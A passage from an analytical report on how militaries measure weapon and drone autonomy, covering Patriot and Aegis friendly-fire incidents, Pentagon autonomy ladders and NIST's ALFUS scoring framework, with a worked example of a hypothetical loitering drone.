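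The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war for the Pentagon and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, eight successfully and the ninth probably successfully. The board blamed the shootdowns on poor IFF, weak links between air defence systems, and Patriot's way of operating, which was "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged the nine missiles.

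Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, so the two mistakes made up 18% of them. When real targets are rare, mistakes can account for a large share of engagements even if the chance of misclassifying each friendly aircraft is tiny.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley's research suggests that more involvement alone would achieve little. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

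Hawley's team traced the shootdowns to decisions that designers and commanders had made years earlier. As in Bainbridge's account of industrial automation, designers had left the hard cases to the operators without checking whether people could handle them. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this finding wasn't incorporated into training. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Its culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Hawley's team described the result as automation bias. The Army's own board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

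Hawley doesn't think better training can fully overcome people's weakness at supervising reliable machines. He argues that a badly trained crew makes an automated system "a de facto fully automated system", whatever formal powers the crew has. But he accepts that some attacks require automatic mode. If dozens of missiles arrive together, operators who insist on checking each one may let some through.

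This diagnosis rests on two shootdowns, and Hawley was not a neutral observer, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992. However, the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions in its own inquiry, which it finished before his team reported. The Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software, intended to correct many of the faults, also supports him. Shootdowns of simulated friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent, and the training before the test had repeated many of the old weaknesses. By 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley found that it had not made training much longer.

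### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

Fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, the crew of an Aegis cruiser made a worse mistake, even though the system's information was largely correct. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air 655, took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain ordered the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

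The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's recorded data showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian IFF signal, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military signal. The investigators suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw. The large displays didn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it as numbers on small screens and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

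The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Even by the British figure, that is several times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had. The Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification by the computer, while the Vincennes crew misread correct data. Requiring a person's approval protects against a computer's wrong classification only if that person has other information, and it creates the possibility that the person will misread correct data.

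Hawley searched 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot and found no mention of the Vincennes incident, although specialists had discussed it widely. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines Patriot and the Vincennes incident together, along with the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both of its crew ejected safely, as Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy later released a summary of its findings, which The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* covered. The investigators faulted the captain's decision to fire, making this a human error, as on the Vincennes.

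### What a mode tells an outsider

The engagement mode determines what an air defence system does if its crew do nothing. A Patriot battery holds its fire in semiautomatic mode but shoots in automatic mode if its launchers are ready. Knowing the mode helps an outsider judge what might happen if a crew is distracted or has lost contact with headquarters.

It shows much less about the control an attentive crew exercises. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) suggests that such control has three parts. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to know that the attack is lawful. The designers have tested the weapon and the armed force has trained the operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

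An operating mode relates only to the first part, and not very reliably. The crew that shot down the Tornado may well have made a conscious decision, but it was badly informed. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director consciously ordered the launchers to ready without intending to attack. The name of a mode does not indicate how good the classification criteria are or how well the crew was trained.

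Automatic mode can also involve a good deal of human judgement. A commander might check the criteria, then switch it on for ten minutes during a missile attack, in airspace that friendly aircraft have left. That commander may have more control over what the battery hits than an operator in semiautomatic mode who presses the button whenever a target reaches the top of the queue.

A Patriot crew that loses contact with headquarters has less information but can still stop an engagement. If operating with and without a link count as separate modes for the example drone, then its mode does determine whether anyone can intervene.

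To find out how much control a crew had in an engagement, an investigator would need to know the mode, the state of the launchers, the firing rules in force, what the display showed, and when each person acted. Some of this may be recorded, since the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* lists a data recorder among the control station's equipment. But armed forces rarely publish such details, and the British summary of the Tornado inquiry did not even include the mode.

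Exercises could provide evidence, before anyone is killed, of how much control crews exert over launches. The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". If trainers inserted false tracks into such scenarios, they could count how many the crew refused to engage. A crew that approved engaging all of them would be consenting to each launch without exerting much control.

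## Autonomy ladders in US plans for uncrewed systems

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision. In 2000 the Pentagon wanted to measure the progress of its research on uncrewed aircraft. A research programme called the Fixed Wing Vehicle Initiative needed an autonomy metric, according to the Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), and the Air Force Research Laboratory supplied ten Autonomous Control Levels. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) presents them as "a standard for measuring progress". Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's list, the new scale implied that a higher level was better.

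Bruce Clough, an engineer at the laboratory, explained the thinking behind the levels in a 2002 conference paper, *Metrics, Schmetrics!* The measure had to be simple enough for senior managers to grasp from a couple of slides, cover past and future aircraft, and be detailed enough to show what a research budget had bought. Clough distinguished automatic systems, which do exactly what their programmers specified, from autonomous ones, which have choices to make.

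### The rungs and the columns

The ladder has two versions. The Pentagon's roadmaps give each level a short label, while Clough's paper has a longer table that starts at level zero.

| Level | Roadmap label | Clough's description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Remotely piloted vehicle |
| 1 | Remotely guided | Carries out a preplanned mission |
| 2 | Real-time health diagnosis | Changeable mission |
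| 3 | Adapts to failures and flight conditions | Robust response to faults and events |
| 4 | Replans its route on board | Adapts to faults and events |
| 5 | Group coordination | Several vehicles coordinate in real time |
| 6 | Group tactical replanning | Several vehicles cooperate in real time |
| 7 | Group tactical goals | Battlespace knowledge |
| 8 | Distributed control | Battlespace cognizance |
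| 9 | Group strategic goals | Battlespace swarm cognizance |
| 10 | Fully autonomous swarms | Fully autonomous |

Clough described each level in four columns based on the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of combat used by American fighter pilots: what the aircraft perceives, how it analyses this and coordinates with others, what it decides, and what it can do. At level 2, an aircraft monitors its own condition and follows either a stored plan or a new one sent from the ground. At level 4, it works out a new route by itself. At level 8, a group of aircraft gets a broad goal, such as hunting for Scud missile launchers, and chooses targets of opportunity.

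The roadmap's labels from level 5 upwards describe groups of aircraft, so an aircraft that works alone can't get past level 4, however little help it needs. This explains why the Department of Defense put Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, between levels 2 and 3 in 2001, even though it could take off, fly its mission and land without a pilot steering it. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, much of its flying would rank near the top.

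The next two roadmaps put the aircraft on a chart. The Department of Defense's *UAS Roadmap 2005* (2005) placed Predator, which a pilot flew by radio link, near level 2. Global Hawk and Shadow, a small Army drone, shared a single label on its chart. According to the same document, a Shadow weighed about 100 kg without fuel or payload and cost $390,000 without its sensors, while a Global Hawk weighed more than four tonnes and cost $19 million. A buyer could learn from the shared position only that the two aircraft had reached a similar stage in flying themselves.

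### Forecasts by calendar year

The charts had ten levels of autonomy on the vertical axis and the years 1955 to 2025 on the horizontal axis. In 2002 the Department of Defense plotted aircraft already in service alongside three combat drones still in development, which were the Air Force and Navy versions of an uncrewed combat aircraft and an armed helicopter called UCAR. By 2005 the two combat-aircraft projects had merged into J-UCAS, and the Department had changed the labels to the more cautious "J-UCAS Goal" and "UCAR Goal".

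In 2001 the Navy aimed to demonstrate level 7 by 2008, and the Air Force aimed for level 6 by 2007 and level 8 by 2013. The National Academies' *Review of ONR's Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles Program* (2000) had already called the Navy's vision for these aircraft "extremely ambitious". In that vision, a person would set the mission for cooperating aircraft and software would handle the details.

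The Department of Defense drew the chart as one of several "Moore's Law-style trends", next to a graph of processor speed. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or so. Autonomy levels, unlike transistor counts, only give a ranking. The Air Force's goals appear to rise about one level every two years until 2007 and one every three years after that, which suggests that progress would slow down. But the same plan would have shown no slowdown if the laboratory had split level 7 into two levels.

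The roadmaps were wrong even about processor speed, a trend that could be measured. The 2001 roadmap forecast chips running at 1,000 gigahertz by 2013, and its successor moved the date to between 2015 and 2020. Clock speeds instead levelled off at a few gigahertz in the mid-2000s, and manufacturers found other ways to make computers faster.

### What the armed forces got

The services set goals for demonstrations, and the 2001 roadmap allowed 15 years to turn a laboratory demonstration into fielded equipment. An aircraft based on a level 6 demonstration in 2007 would therefore have entered service in about 2022.

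The ladder was at first quite accurate as a forecast of demonstrations. In February 2005 two X-45As, Boeing's prototypes for the combat-drone programme, were patrolling in a test when they received an alert about a simulated air-defence site. Their computers worked out which aircraft had the better position, fuel and weapons for the attack. That aircraft changed course, and a pilot on the ground authorised the strike. This seems close to level 6, "group tactical replanning", which the Air Force had projected for two years later.

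But the Pentagon cancelled J-UCAS in 2006, and UCAR never flew. The Navy continued with a related aircraft, the X-47B, which landed on a carrier in 2013 and refuelled in flight in 2015. The 2005 roadmap had expected automated refuelling to be ready for service between 2010 and 2015, so the technology arrived roughly on time, but the X-47B never entered service. The first prototype of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, first flew in August 2025, the last year the old charts covered.

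Swarms followed a similar course. FlightGlobal reported a Navy-led plan to deploy integrated swarms of land, sea and air vehicles after 2015. In October 2016, three Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over a test range, where they flew in formation without a leader. The test involved only one kind of aircraft.

The drones used in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan needed many people to operate them. Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013), in *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, a survey of military plans for the research organisation MITRE, put the crew of a single Predator at four operators. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* gives the Air Force's estimate that keeping 65 patrols in the air around the clock took 1,750 pilots, or about 27 per patrol. Ten years earlier, the Pentagon had expected one crew to handle several aircraft "in the mid term".

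The forecasts were better at predicting what engineers could demonstrate than what the armed forces would buy. The chart left out budgets, rivalry between projects and the demands of two wars. The Pentagon had called its 2001 roadmap "descriptive, not prescriptive", but the pictures encouraged a bolder reading. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* said the 2005 plan predicted "near-sentient robots", some capable of air-to-air combat.

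### What managers gained and what they assumed

A ladder gave managers a common target and made it easier to ask the Air Force and the Navy the same question. A laboratory director could ask for money to get from level 4 to level 6, and a non-engineer could see that this meant moving from one aircraft to several. The 2001 roadmap also suggested comparing planned technologies with the trends to find programmes attempting too little or too much.

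In return, managers had to accept that each rung is harder than the one below. This is plausible for levels 2 to 4, since an aircraft that can't detect a fault can hardly adapt to it. It is much less plausible between levels 4 and 5, because handling faults and coordinating as a group are different skills, and neither is a step towards the other. The Perdix drones coordinated as a group, but they were cheap and expendable, so their designers had little reason to make each one diagnose and work around its own faults. Surviving a fault matters a great deal for a Global Hawk, which may not need to fly in a group at all.

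The ladder also gave each vehicle a single level of autonomy. Grabowski and Rajkowski found that, before 2011, military plans had treated autonomy as a general quality of increasingly advanced vehicles and rarely as a subject of its own. The Pentagon's accounts also grouped autonomy with vehicle hardware. In 2001 they listed about $106 million for three projects with "autonomy" or "autonomous" in their names, all under "platforms", alongside engines and airframes.

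The roadmap's chart plotted J-UCAS as a single point, but engineers who built control stations couldn't use one level for a whole system. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes a test station for operators of several drones. The station's designers, who had worked with operators in the J-UCAS programme, defined separate levels for allocating tasks, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons.

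None of the ten labels on the roadmap's ladder refers to firing a weapon or choosing a target. In 2005 the Department of Defense forecast that automatic recognition of military vehicles would arrive between 2005 and 2010, but it listed this in a separate table of capabilities, with sensors and data links. An aircraft could therefore gain the ability to recognize a tank without moving up the ladder.

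### Army and Navy scales

The Army needed different levels because ground vehicles encounter ditches, walls and people. Future Combat Systems, a large Army programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009, used its own ten levels for uncrewed vehicles. They ran from remote control and preplanned missions, through avoiding hazards and recognising objects, to vehicles working together and full autonomy. Level 5 meant avoiding hazards without help on the Army's scale but coordinating with other aircraft on the Air Force's. Clough and several Army offices later contributed to a scale by NIST, the US standards institute, that was meant to cover all uncrewed systems.

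The Navy's 2007 plan for uncrewed boats had only three levels: manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous. A semi-autonomous boat might travel to its station and switch on its sensors by itself, but need its operator's permission to fire. This scale is coarse, but it covers the decision to use a weapon, which the Air Force's ten labels leave out.

*Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief* (Junker, 2011), a later briefing by a Navy research official, used a headcount instead of a ladder. It plotted the number of people needed to support a machine against the complexity of its task, with zero people as the ideal. The stages ran from direct control through explicit programming to loose supervision. An air force can check a headcount and try to reduce a figure such as 27 pilots per patrol. But the measure can mislead, because a force can also cut the number of people by supervising less.

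### The four levels of 2011

By 2011 the Department of Defense was planning for air, land and sea vehicles in one document, and autonomy levels based on route planning and formation flying no longer suited all the vehicles. The department instead used a table of four levels defined by the person's role.

| Level | Name | How person and machine divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human operated | The person makes all decisions, though the machine may provide information from its sensors |
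| 2 | Human delegated | The machine performs functions that the person switches on and off, such as engine control |
| 3 | Human supervised | Person and machine can both start actions, but the machine only within its current tasks |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | The machine turns goals set by people into tasks and performs them without human interaction |

This is much closer to Sheridan and Verplank than to Clough, since a single aircraft can reach the top level and a tightly controlled swarm can be at the bottom. The table is vaguer than the 1978 list, though, about whether a person must approve each action or need only have time to stop it, which is the point that matters most for weapons. A supervised machine at level 3 can start actions within its tasks, but the description does not specify which of the two applies.

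When the Pentagon applied the table to weapons, it rated one function rather than the whole system, despite the table's wording. It placed armed uncrewed systems at level 1 "for engagement decisions" because people decided whether to use force and which target to attack. Level 1 would have been wrong for the whole vehicle, since these drones had autopilots. The Pentagon gave level 3 to the automatic modes of defensive weapons on crewed ships and at bases, modes like those of Aegis and Phalanx.

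They also wanted the level of autonomy to change during a mission according to the operator's workload and apparent intent, which is called sliding autonomy. A Navy research plan, *Autonomy and Unmanned Systems*, likewise lists "dynamically changing levels of autonomy" among its objectives. The maker of a vehicle with sliding autonomy can't accurately report a single level for it, because the vehicle operates across a range of levels.

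### After 2012

About a year after the four-level table was published, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to give up such schemes. The next two roadmaps had a different emphasis. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the Pentagon used the 2013 edition to distinguish unmanned from autonomous systems and raise ethical questions about policy. It described automation as using technology to "decrease or eliminate specific human activities", which focuses on particular tasks rather than a vehicle's overall level of autonomy.

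The 2017 to 2042 edition of the roadmap, published in August 2018, was organised around four themes, including autonomy. Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) quotes its aim of a flexible foundation that could accommodate "unforeseen disruptive technologies". A chart that assigns a level of autonomy to each decade is less useful to planners who expect such surprises. The Department of Defense still expected a great deal from autonomy, calling it a potential "force multiplier".

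The Pentagon's current weapons policy, a 2023 directive, uses categories instead of numbered levels. The directive, whose definitions Just Security defended in 2026, separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It also has a category for autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. These categories work much like a short scale, but they apply only to selecting and engaging targets. Programme offices may well still use numbered levels for navigation or teamwork, which the directive does not cover.

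The idea of a path towards full autonomy also remained in use after the charts stopped appearing. In *Beyond the buzzwords*, written for the Australian air force, Joyce (2025) sets out a "course to fully autonomous combat aircraft" that starts from the remotely piloted Predator and Reaper.

### The example drone on both scales

The example drone ranks low on the Air Force's ladder because it flies a set route, can't plan a new one, doesn't diagnose its own faults and doesn't work with other drones. In Clough's table it is at level 1, a vehicle that carries out a preplanned mission. The roadmap labels fit less well. The drone steers itself, so "remotely guided" is the wrong description, but it doesn't qualify for level 2 either.

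Losing the radio link changes none of this, so the drone stays at level 1 while it chooses a vehicle and destroys it. Choosing targets of opportunity, however, is a level 8 ability in Clough's "decide" column. If an aircraft has to satisfy every column to reach a level, the drone's most dangerous ability doesn't affect its rating. If the best column sets the level, the drone, which still can't fly around a thunderstorm, rises from level 1 to level 8 when someone jams its link.

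When an ordinary remotely piloted military aircraft loses contact, it flies a holding pattern until its fuel runs low and then returns to base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Both this response and that of the drone that attacks are preplanned, so both aircraft would be at level 1 for this behaviour.

The 2011 table separates them if each function is rated on its own. While the link works, the example drone is at level 2 for flying, because the operator has delegated it. It is at level 1 for engagement, because marking possible tanks only provides information and a person decides whether to attack. When the link fails, it moves to level 4 for engagement. That level is an imperfect fit, because the table allows for a person to step in during an emergency, perhaps after a delay, and nobody can reach this drone. Three pages earlier, the same roadmap defines "automatic" systems as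 fully preprogrammed. That arguably covers a program that compares a score with a threshold, so the drone could be only automatic under this definition even though the table rates it fully autonomous.

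## NIST's Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems

By 2003 the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Science Board and the Army Maneuver Support Center had each written their own levels of autonomy, and NASA was working on a set for a crewed spacecraft. On 18 July 2003 NIST brought together people from more than 20 military and civilian government organisations to start work on a common framework, called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS).

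The group first wrote a glossary, which it published in January 2004. It also chose the Army's Future Combat Systems programme as its first customer. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I* (Huang, 2008) gives two reasons for this choice. The programme had the Department of Defense's largest collection of robots that were expected to become more autonomous, and its engineers by then needed definitions of autonomy to write specifications. Its contractors joined the workshops in 2004. The main account of the framework, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), describes the results of 17 workshops and lists many questions that the group had not settled.

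### Three axes

The group rated an uncrewed system on three axes, for a given mission in a given environment, and called the result "contextual autonomous capability". It argued that independence from people is not enough by itself, because the machine's task and surroundings also matter. Its example was a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without help but which few people would call highly autonomous.

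| Axis | Main metrics |
|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Number of subtasks, functions and vehicles involved; precision and knowledge required; collaboration with others; share of the planning done during the mission; awareness of the situation |
| Environmental complexity | Share of possible moves that would work; how fast the surroundings change; how easily the system can recognise objects; terrain, weather, traffic, obstacles, radio interference, enemy fire and decoys |
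| Human independence | Share of mission time in which people intervene; share of the plan that people prepare; how detailed their orders are; whether the system starts communication; operators' workload |

The second axis was originally called "environmental difficulty". The group renamed it because they decided "difficulty" was too subjective, although the new name doesn't make the axis much easier to measure. Their main idea was to divide the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would work for its task. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every move would work, so the ratio is 1. If only two of 20 possible moves would work, the ratio is 10, and if none would, it is infinite.

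This ratio leaves out how hard it is to execute the correct move. A robot crossing a bridge may have only one sensible option, to drive straight on, but a bridge 5% wider than the robot is much harder to steer across than a broad one. The group therefore added grades of difficulty, from open ground to a gap too narrow for the vehicle. In 2007 the group still had no scale for turning the ratio into a score.

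Human independence is easier to measure, at least in part. An observer can time how long an operator spends intervening. Another metric ranks the orders people give, from direct control of a motor, through routes and tactical goals, up to a whole mission. The group also considered using Sheridan's levels, the best-known scale of autonomy, as one metric on this axis.

At the group's first workshop, "level of autonomy" covered all three axes, but by 2007 it referred only to human independence, with the other two axes as context. The meaning of an "ALFUS level" in a document therefore depends on which definition the writer used. Under the later definition, an ant might have the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous military robot, and only the other two axes would show the difference. The group discussed this comparison but did not decide whether levels should apply across all systems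 or only within one kind of system.

The mission and environment axes also overlap. An adversary adds to mission complexity, and enemy fire and decoys add to environmental complexity, so a vehicle that faces an enemy may get credit twice. The group considered merging the two axes but kept them separate.

### From subtasks to a score

To score a vehicle, an evaluator breaks its mission into tasks and subtasks until each is small enough to judge. In the group's example, the mission is to reconnoitre a route. One task is to follow another vehicle tactically, and part of that task is to move to a standoff position, a point at a safe distance. The evaluator scores each of the smallest subtasks on every metric and combines the results into one score for that subtask, then combines the subtask scores into a score for the task above, and continues up to the whole mission. The evaluator does this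 separately for each axis.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with two mission metrics for the move to the standoff position. One has a score of 6 and a weight of 1, and the other has a score of 8 and a weight of 1.2, which gives (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

The group's formula divides by the number of metrics, whereas an ordinary weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, here 2.2, which gives about 7.1. With these weights, the group's formula would turn two perfect scores of 10 into 11, on a scale that ends at 10. The group hadn't decided whether the weights should add up to a fixed total. Its example also broke its interim rule, which allowed only weights of 0, for an irrelevant metric, and 1.

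It was also unsure about averaging at all. Suppose a vehicle scores high for tactical behaviour and low for perception. It can't carry out clever tactics if it can't see what is around it, so Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower score in such cases. Huang, in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, a set of slides about the project, compares three methods for the mission axis:

- Adding up all the metrics is simple, but a 7 may conceal one very poor result, such as a long delay before the vehicle responds.
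- Taking the lowest metric gives more assurance, but may force a maker to spend heavily on improving every weak point.
- A hybrid method adds up the metrics within each of four groups, for observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and then takes the lowest group.

According to NIST's draft report of the October 2004 workshop, the Army programme's lead contractors asked for guidelines on weights and scoring to be "as specific as possible", and the group aimed to include them in a spreadsheet tool by the next workshop. Three years later, the group still had no comprehensive guidelines for weights and had stopped concentrating on the tool until members could agree on the metrics.

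### The summary level from 0 to 10

The group also wrote a summary table for executives, since few managers want to read a spreadsheet of subtask scores. The shortened version below describes bands of levels on each axis.

| Level | Mission | Environment | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The simplest tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |
| 1–3 | Tasks for one subsystem | Static and simple, with low risks | Decide and set waypoints; interact 66–95% of the time |
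| 4–6 | Tasks for one vehicle, with limited planning on the move | Changing but simple, with medium risks | Approve decisions and set tactical goals; interact 36–65% of the time |
| 7–9 | Team missions, with much planning on the move | Fast-changing, complex and hostile | Set strategic goals and receive information; interact 6–35% of the time |
| 10 | Missions for teams of teams, at a human level of performance | The most extreme | Interact hardly at all |

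The table doesn't automatically convert detailed scores into a level. The detailed scores are for testers and engineers, while the summary is for people who write requirements or explain them to decision-makers. Each programme could use the descriptions to define its own levels, so a level 6 in one programme might not match a level 6 in another, although the group had set out to provide common terms.

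An appendix tries a more mechanical method. Each axis gets 1, 2 or 3 points for the three middle bands, or no points for level 0, and the sum gives an overall level from 0 to 9. Level 10 is separate and represents the ultimate goal. A vehicle that copes moderately well with everything, with 2 points on every axis, is at level 6. So is a vehicle that carries out complex missions almost unaided but only in the simplest surroundings, with 3 points for its missions, 3 for independence and none for its environment.

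The group offered this method as a hypothesis and had doubts about using any single number. It thought a weighted average of the three axes was possible but "probably an over-simplified index", and it greyed out the number in its diagram of the framework.

### Two vehicles and a change of weights

An example with invented vehicles and scores shows why the group was right to be cautious. Vehicle A scores 8 for mission, 3 for environment and 9 for independence, while vehicle B scores 5, 8 and 6. A might be a machine that scouts flat desert with little help, and B one that searches rubble with an operator approving its decisions.

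With equal weights, A averages (8 + 3 + 9) / 3, or 6.67, and B averages (5 + 8 + 6) / 3, or 6.33. If the environment counts double, A averages (8 + 3 + 3 + 9) / 4, or 5.75, and B averages (5 + 8 + 8 + 6) / 4, or 6.75. The table adds two other methods the group considered, with the lowest-score rule applied across axes rather than within a single axis.

| Method | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
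| Average with equal weights | 6.67 | 6.33 | A |
| Average with double weight on environment | 5.75 | 6.75 | B |
| Points for each band, added up | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| Lowest of the three scores | 3 | 5 | B |

The two averages are equal when the environment has a weight of only 1.2, the same weight that Huang and colleagues gave one metric in their illustration. A buyer who preferred B could put it ahead with a weight of 1.3 instead of 2, and few readers of the final report would notice.

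Weights can be reasonable if someone states their purpose. A rescue service that works in collapsed buildings has good reason to give the environment more weight, and the group meant each programme to weight the axes by what was critical to it. But the average then shows how well a vehicle suits that programme, but not whether it is more autonomous than another in general, and a programme with different weights can't use the figure.

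Even with agreed weights, the average would depend on how the levels are numbered, because the scores are largely ranks. If the group had numbered the level for B's surroundings 10 instead of 8, B would average 7 with equal weights and overtake A.

Some of the underlying metrics can be compared as ratios. An operator who intervenes for 40% of a mission does so for twice as long as one who intervenes for 20%. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) distinguishes measures on a ratio scale, which allow such comparisons, from ordinal frameworks such as the Air Force's ladder. ALFUS mixes the two, so when an evaluator averages a percentage of time with a rank for hostile terrain, the result has no clear unit.

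Comparing vehicles on each axis separately avoids most of this. A vehicle that scored 8, 8 and 9 would be at least as good as A and B on every axis, so it would rank at least as high as either under any positive weights. If a mission requires an environment score of 6, only B of the two meets the requirement, whatever their averages. The group intended a similar use when it proposed that risk increases with the gap, on any of the three axes, between what a mission requires and what a vehicle can do.

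The separate axes are also useful for writing requirements that a tester can check. A sample specification in Huang's slides, for operation in fields and sparse forest, calls for a 90% success rate, an operator who has six months' training and intervenes 20% of the time, and communication dropouts of no more than 20 seconds.

### Scoring the example drone

The framework may not cover the example drone. The group's definition of an uncrewed system includes "unattended munitions" but excludes missiles, and a loitering drone that dives into its target resembles both. The scores below apply only if the drone qualifies.

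They also assume daylight over open farmland, with some moving vehicles but no decoys, and that an operator spends three of the 30 minutes checking and confirming targets. In the second case, a jammer cuts the link before the drone has found anything. The scores are the author's judgements, based on the summary table.

| Axis | Link working | Link jammed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | 3 | 3 | The drone works alone on a set route and does very little planning |
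| Environment | 5 | 7 | The surroundings are changing but simple; jamming makes them hostile |
| Independence | 5 | 9 | A person approves each target; after jamming nobody does |
| Average, equal weights | 4.33 | 6.33 | |

The independence score with the link working is debatable. Three minutes out of 30 is 10% of the mission, which belongs in the 7–9 band, but approval by a person belongs in the 4–6 band. The score of 5 gives more weight to the approval than to the time it takes, which seems right for a weapon because an operator can refuse an attack in a second. The jammed drone gets 9 rather than 10 because level 10 also requires it to negotiate with the appropriate people, and it can't communicate with anyone.

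A bottom-up calculation gives a different answer. Suppose the mission has five subtasks, and the evaluator considers only what people do during each one. Flying, searching and classifying each score 9 for independence, choosing a target scores 5, and the final dive scores 8 because the operator can still abort most of it. The average is 8. After jamming, all five score 9, so losing all human say over the target raises the average by only one point. If the evaluator splits flying into take-off, climb, cruise and descent, each scoring 9, the average before jamming is about 8.4, so the increase is even smaller. Dividing the harmless parts of the mission more finely reduces the dangerous part's effect on the average, unless the weights correct for it.

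Unlike the earlier scales, ALFUS accounts for the difficulty of the environment. If the drone searched a town full of lorries, wrecks and decoys instead of farmland, its level for the decision to attack would stay the same on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but its ALFUS environment score would rise to perhaps 8 or 9. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to launch it. However, a higher environment score also raises the average, so the drone gets credit for being somewhere that tanks are harder to tell from tractors.

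Strictly, the drone should get those points only if it can perform its mission there. The group defined capability by the missions a system can perform, and expected the mission's goals to specify requirements like precision and safety margins. A drone that attacks tractors in a town hasn't performed its mission, so it shouldn't score an 8. Even the 7 for jammed farmland is provisional until someone has tested the classifier under those conditions.

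### What became of the framework

The Army programme's lead contractors drew on the group's approach to define their own five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. The Pentagon cancelled the programme, the framework's first customer, in 2009.

By then the group had moved to SAE, an engineering standards body best known for its work on cars and aircraft. In January 2008 it became a subcommittee for performance measures within SAE's committee on uncrewed systems. SAE International's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2013) turned the group's vocabulary, but not its scoring method, into a recommended practice. SAE reaffirmed the document in 2019 and gave it the status "stabilized" in June 2025, as SAE International's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2025) records. This status means that SAE no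 longer plans to review the document regularly.

The vocabulary had spread earlier too. Huang names three standards from ASTM, another standards body, that adopted or cited the group's terms to a significant extent. They cover search-and-rescue robots, uncrewed aircraft and undersea vehicles. A Department of Defense guide to the safety of uncrewed systems also used the terms. It is easier to agree on terms than on weights, and shared definitions are useful to an engineer who only needs to know what a contract means by "teleoperation".

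Several of the same people at NIST went on to a broader project on the performance of uncrewed systems. From that project, *Performance Measures Framework for Unmanned Systems (PerMFUS)* (Huang, Messina and colleagues, 2012) characterises performance requirements by the mission, the environment and the features of the system itself. It keeps the first two axes of ALFUS, but human independence is no longer the third. The ALFUS group had already discussed a possible fourth axis for the machine's own equipment and abilities. *A-UGV Capabilities*, a guide by Bostelman and Messina for ground vehicles with no operator on board, recommends separate levels for automatic, automated and autonomous vehicles.

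Researchers elsewhere have kept using the three axes and the summary table. Tests of small drones described in *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) use similar axes, and *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) reproduces the table from 0 to 10. *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (2019) applies the framework to military missions. It presents the points method from the appendix as the way to obtain an overall level, but omits the group's warning that the method was a hypothesis. *Autonomy levels*, part of an online robotics course from roboticlab.eu, is more careful, describing ALFUS as a model for combining test results rather than a test in itself, and saying that its drawbacks prevent it from being applied directly.

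## Measuring the autonomy of uncrewed vehicles in tests

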